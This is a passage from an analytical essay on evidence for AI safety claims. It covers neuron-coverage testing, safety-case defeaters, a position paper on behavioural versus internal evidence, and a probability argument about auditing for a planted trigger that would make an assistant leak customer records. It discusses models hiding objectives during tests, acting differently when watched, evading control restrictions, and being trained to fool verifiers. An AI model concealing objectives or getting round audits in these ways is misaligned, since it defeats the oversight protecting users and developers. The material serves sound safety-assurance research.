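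Pei and colleagues then searched for inputs that would cover more neurons and make several networks trained for the same task disagree. They found thousands of errors. One driving network steered correctly on a photograph of a road but turned towards the guardrail on a slightly darker copy.

It is less clear that neuron coverage was responsible. In three experiments on handwritten digits, adding neuron coverage to the search raised coverage by just over one percentage point and produced 10% to 14% fewer disagreements. The disagreements were more varied, which Pei and colleagues consider more important than their number, since many errors can share one cause. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that faults credited to high coverage were more likely found by the search for errors.

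In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested whether raising neuron coverage makes tests better. They used eight networks that recognised digits, recognised objects or steered a car. For each test suite, they took 100 images and applied one of two standard attacks, which change an image slightly so that the network gets it wrong. They added a term to the attack that rewarded activating more neurons, and varied its weight. In all, they made 2,095 test suites with over 200,000 images.

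Of 64 correlations between neuron coverage and the attacks' success rate, only two were both strong and positive, while 33 were negative. As the weight on coverage rose from zero to its maximum, the average success rate fell from 65% to 35%. Raising coverage also tended to make the images less natural and the networks' predictions less varied. In one case, the researchers started with equal numbers of each digit, but after they raised coverage, the network classified 45% of the images as an 8.

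Some of the drop in attack success is expected, because an attack that pursues a second goal will usually do worse at the first. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the objective, but they don't call it useless.

Neuron coverage can miss mistakes that occur when certain neurons are active together. Pei and colleagues imagine a network that mistakes a clown for a car because its neurons for "nose" and "red" are both active. A test suite with an ordinary face and a red car would cover both neurons without revealing the mistake. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) describes neuron coverage as the counterpart of statement coverage, the weakest of the aviation criteria.

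More elaborate measures have other problems. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, examine a 2023 measure based on how much neurons' outputs vary. If a neuron outputs 10 on one test and −10 on another, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so extra tests can reduce the coverage score. The measure's inventors suggested ignoring tests that lower the score, but the result then depends on the order in which the tests run. Kim and colleagues attribute the problem to networks' lack of discrete units like the statements and branches that make coverage easy to count in code.

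Researchers choose how many seemingly discrete units a feature dictionary contains. A developer that promised to explain 95% of these units could meet the target by training a smaller dictionary or accepting vaguer descriptions. It could also leave the most confusing 5% unexplained, although a reviewer might want to examine those first.

The neuron-coverage experiments tested fairly small networks, so they are only an analogy for explaining large ones. Still, they are a reason to use coverage counts the way aviation engineers do. A list of the entries that nobody can explain, with a reason for each, would help a reviewer more than the percentage explained.

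### Four claims and their defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false even if the evidence for it is true. One defeater for the claim that a model has no deceptive feature is that the dictionary the auditors read might be incomplete. Reviewers can look for defeaters more easily when a safety case explains how its evidence supports its claims. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published framework for giving no argument that connects its evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack.

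Different kinds of claim need different coverage and face different defeaters. For a claim that a hazard is absent, such as "this assistant cannot send email", the population is every route by which the assistant could send email. If engineers have connected it to 12 tools, they can check all 12, whereas a sample of six would leave half of them unchecked. The remaining defeater is a route missing from the list. For instance, one of the tools might run code that sends email. "This assistant cannot deceive its users" has the same form, but its population is every mechanism in the model that could produce deception. No one can yet list those mechanisms, and a sample of them wouldn't establish the claim.

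A claim about a failure rate is easier to support. To show that fewer than one conversation in 10,000 contains a wrong medicine dose, a company has to cover the conversations that customers will have, but it can do this with a random sample and without looking inside the model. By the rule of three, the sample needs about 30,000 conversations without an error. The claim could still be false if the conversations change, as they might when a hospital starts using the product, or if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

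It is much harder to show that a model behaves well for the right reason than to show that it behaves well. An AI agent might report its own mistakes because its users need to know about them, or because it expects somebody to read the logs. Ordinary tests can't separate these explanations if somebody always reads the logs. The auditor has to cover the mechanisms that produce the reports and situations in which the two reasons would lead to different actions.

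MC/DC changes one condition at a time, which suggests how to design such a test. Auditors could weaken the model's representation of being watched and leave everything else unchanged. If the reports stop, the agent was reporting for the wrong reason. Auditors could then keep supervision fixed and vary how much the mistake matters to the user.

Testing a sample of situations can show that a system acts for the right reason in similar situations, but not that it does so everywhere. The main defeater is that another explanation may fit the same results. In *Interpretability as Alignment*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) cite research suggesting that one behaviour can have several valid explanations. They also warn of "explanation theater", their term for persuasive accounts that fail under scrutiny.

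The last kind of claim is that a monitor will catch a known hazard, such as requests for help with making explosives. The population is all the forms the hazard takes, including requests in other languages and disguised wording. A representative sample of these is enough, and the company doesn't need to know what the rest of the model's features do. But attackers may invent a disguise that wasn't in the sample, and further training may change how the model represents the requests.

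### Whether behavioural tests can support what governments ask for

Seth and Sankarapu argue that governments increasingly ask for the hardest kinds of claims. Their position paper, *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (May 2026), reviews 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks. Many of these, they say, presume evidence about properties such as the absence of hidden objectives, while the evidence governments accept is mostly tests and documents. They checked only four of the 21 against the primary legal text.

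Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests can be enough to support claims about bias or robustness, or to show that a model has some ability. They think evidence from inside the model is necessary to show the absence of deception or hidden objectives, though they don't think interpretability is mature enough to provide it alone. They mainly argue that a model hiding an objective during testing can produce the same results as a model without one. Passing a test is no evidence against a hidden objective if a model with one would be certain to pass.

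This is correct for a model that conceals its objective perfectly, but many models may not. In AuditBench, the three tools that helped the agent most used only the model's text. If tests expose even half of hidden objectives, passing them is some evidence of safety, though weak. Seth and Sankarapu say they would revise their position if evaluators routinely caught such objectives before release without looking inside the model.

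The best reply is that a safety case may not need to claim that the model has no hidden objectives. A developer can restrict what the model can do, so that the harm stays acceptable even if it has a hidden objective. Researchers call this approach AI control. Seth and Sankarapu answer that control measures and internal evidence address different questions, and that laws often concern the model itself. This is a good answer for a company trying to comply with such a law, but it is less persuasive for a reviewer deciding whether to allow a release, who mainly wants to know how much harm could follow. Control still depends on an exhaustive claim, because the developer has to show that the model has no way around the restrictions.

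To supply internal evidence, Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary trial in which an independent verifier reproduces three results for each claim:

- A probe on the model's activations predicts when the claimed behaviour will occur.
- Activation patching, which replaces activations at one point in the model, identifies components that the behaviour depends on.
- A comparison of the model before and after safety training shows that the training produced the mechanism.

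The verifier would set minimum scores in advance, such as at least a 95% chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Seth and Sankarapu cite research in which probes for strategic deception exceeded this minimum and caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

The trial would cover only claims that a verifier can check on a set of examples, such as the claim that a model refuses to give detailed help with biological weapons. A verifier can't check the claim that a model has no hidden objective this way, so the trial alone wouldn't provide the evidence that Seth and Sankarapu find missing.

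They think the strongest objection to their proposal is that a probe can give the same result every time without measuring what matters for safety, so regulators might replace one kind of weak evidence with another. They answer that agreement between three independent kinds of evidence is worth more than any one of them. How much more depends on whether the three really are independent.

### What two checks are worth together

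Imagine that auditors have two ways of finding flaws. The first misses 30% of them and the second misses 20%. If their misses are independent, the chance that both miss a flaw is:

0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, or 6%

But the two checks may miss the same flaws. Suppose that out of 100 flaws, the first check misses 30 and the second misses 20. If all 20 are among the 30, the two checks together still miss 20% of flaws, and the first adds nothing to the second. If none of the 20 are among the 30, the two checks together catch every flaw. The combined miss rate could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 20%, and the two separate miss rates aren't enough to narrow that range.

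The exact formula is:

chance both miss = chance the first misses × chance the second misses what the first missed

Flaws that escape the first check may be unusually subtle. If the first check misses 30% of flaws and the second misses half of those, the two together miss 15%. The second check can still miss only 20% of all flaws if it does well on the ones the first check catches.

Two clean audit results are stronger evidence against a flaw when the checks are independent than when they overlap. If the chance of a flaw starts at 10% and there are no false alarms, two clean results lower it to about 0.7% with independent checks and about 2.2% with checks that overlap completely.

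Auditors can measure how often two checks miss the same flaws by running both on the same models with planted flaws. With 50 planted flaws, they should expect about three to be missed by both checks if the misses are independent, and ten if the misses overlap completely. Reporting only each check's detection rate leaves out this overlap.

Checks that work differently can still share a weakness. The three kinds of evidence in Seth and Sankarapu's proposal could all rely on the same examples of concealment, so a model that concealed something in an unfamiliar way might pass all three. Seth and Sankarapu also acknowledge that a company could train its model to produce the results a verifier looks for.

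### An argument about a rare trigger

Suppose a company wants to claim that its customer-service assistant has no hidden objective set off by a rare trigger. Somebody might, for example, have trained the assistant to reveal customers' records when it reads a certain phrase. The claim covers every possible phrase, so the company can't confirm it by typing phrases.

If someone has planted a phrase that makes a model leak information, finding no leaks in a random sample of conversations would only put an upper bound on how often ordinary customers trigger one. Whoever planted the phrase can still use it at any time. Reading every entry in a feature dictionary wouldn't rule out such a phrase either, because the dictionary may have no entry for something so rare.

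A better approach is to ask when the behaviour could have entered the model. The company might list three possibilities: initial training on general text, later training that turned the model into an assistant, and tampering with the finished file. It should claim separately that this list is complete for the model's weights. The software around the model needs its own review, because it could also contain a malicious instruction.

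Tampering is the easiest to rule out. At the end of training, the company can record a cryptographic fingerprint of the model file, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered even one weight. Comparing it with a fingerprint taken later therefore covers every weight. The main defeater is that somebody might have replaced the recorded fingerprint too.

To check the later training, the company can compare every neuron with the version of the model from before that training, and it can have an auditing agent question the finished assistant. Suppose, as in the calculation above, that the agent misses 30% of planted triggers and the comparison misses 20%. The initial training has no earlier model to compare with, so the company can check it only with the agent.

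Assume that before the audit there was a 2% chance that later training had introduced such an objective and a 1% chance that initial training had. If neither check finds anything or raises false alarms, the remaining chance is:

- about 0.4% if the two checks miss different flaws independently
- about 0.7% if everything the comparison misses also escapes the agent

Even a perfect comparison would leave about 0.3%, all from the initial training. To reduce this further, the company would need better evidence about that stage, perhaps from a search of the training data.

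These figures are probably too optimistic. An agent can discover flattery by chatting, but it has almost no chance of guessing a random string of characters. If it missed 95% of such triggers, the total chance of a hidden objective would fall only from 3% to about 1.4%. The agent's detection rate should therefore be measured on triggers that are as hard to guess as the ones the company is worried about. The company would also have to defend its starting figures of 2% and 1%, which are judgements.

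So the company can't support the claim it wanted to make. It could claim that the chance of such an objective is roughly 1%, under assumptions that a reviewer can challenge. Whether that chance is acceptable depends on what the assistant could do with the objective. If the assistant can read the whole customer database, a 1% chance of a hidden instruction to leak the data is hard to accept.

The company could instead let the assistant open only the record of the customer who has logged in. It could then claim that no conversation can expose anyone else's record, whatever the model's objectives. The population for this claim is the list of permissions, which the company's engineers wrote and can check in full. A bug in the software that enforces those permissions would still make the claim false.
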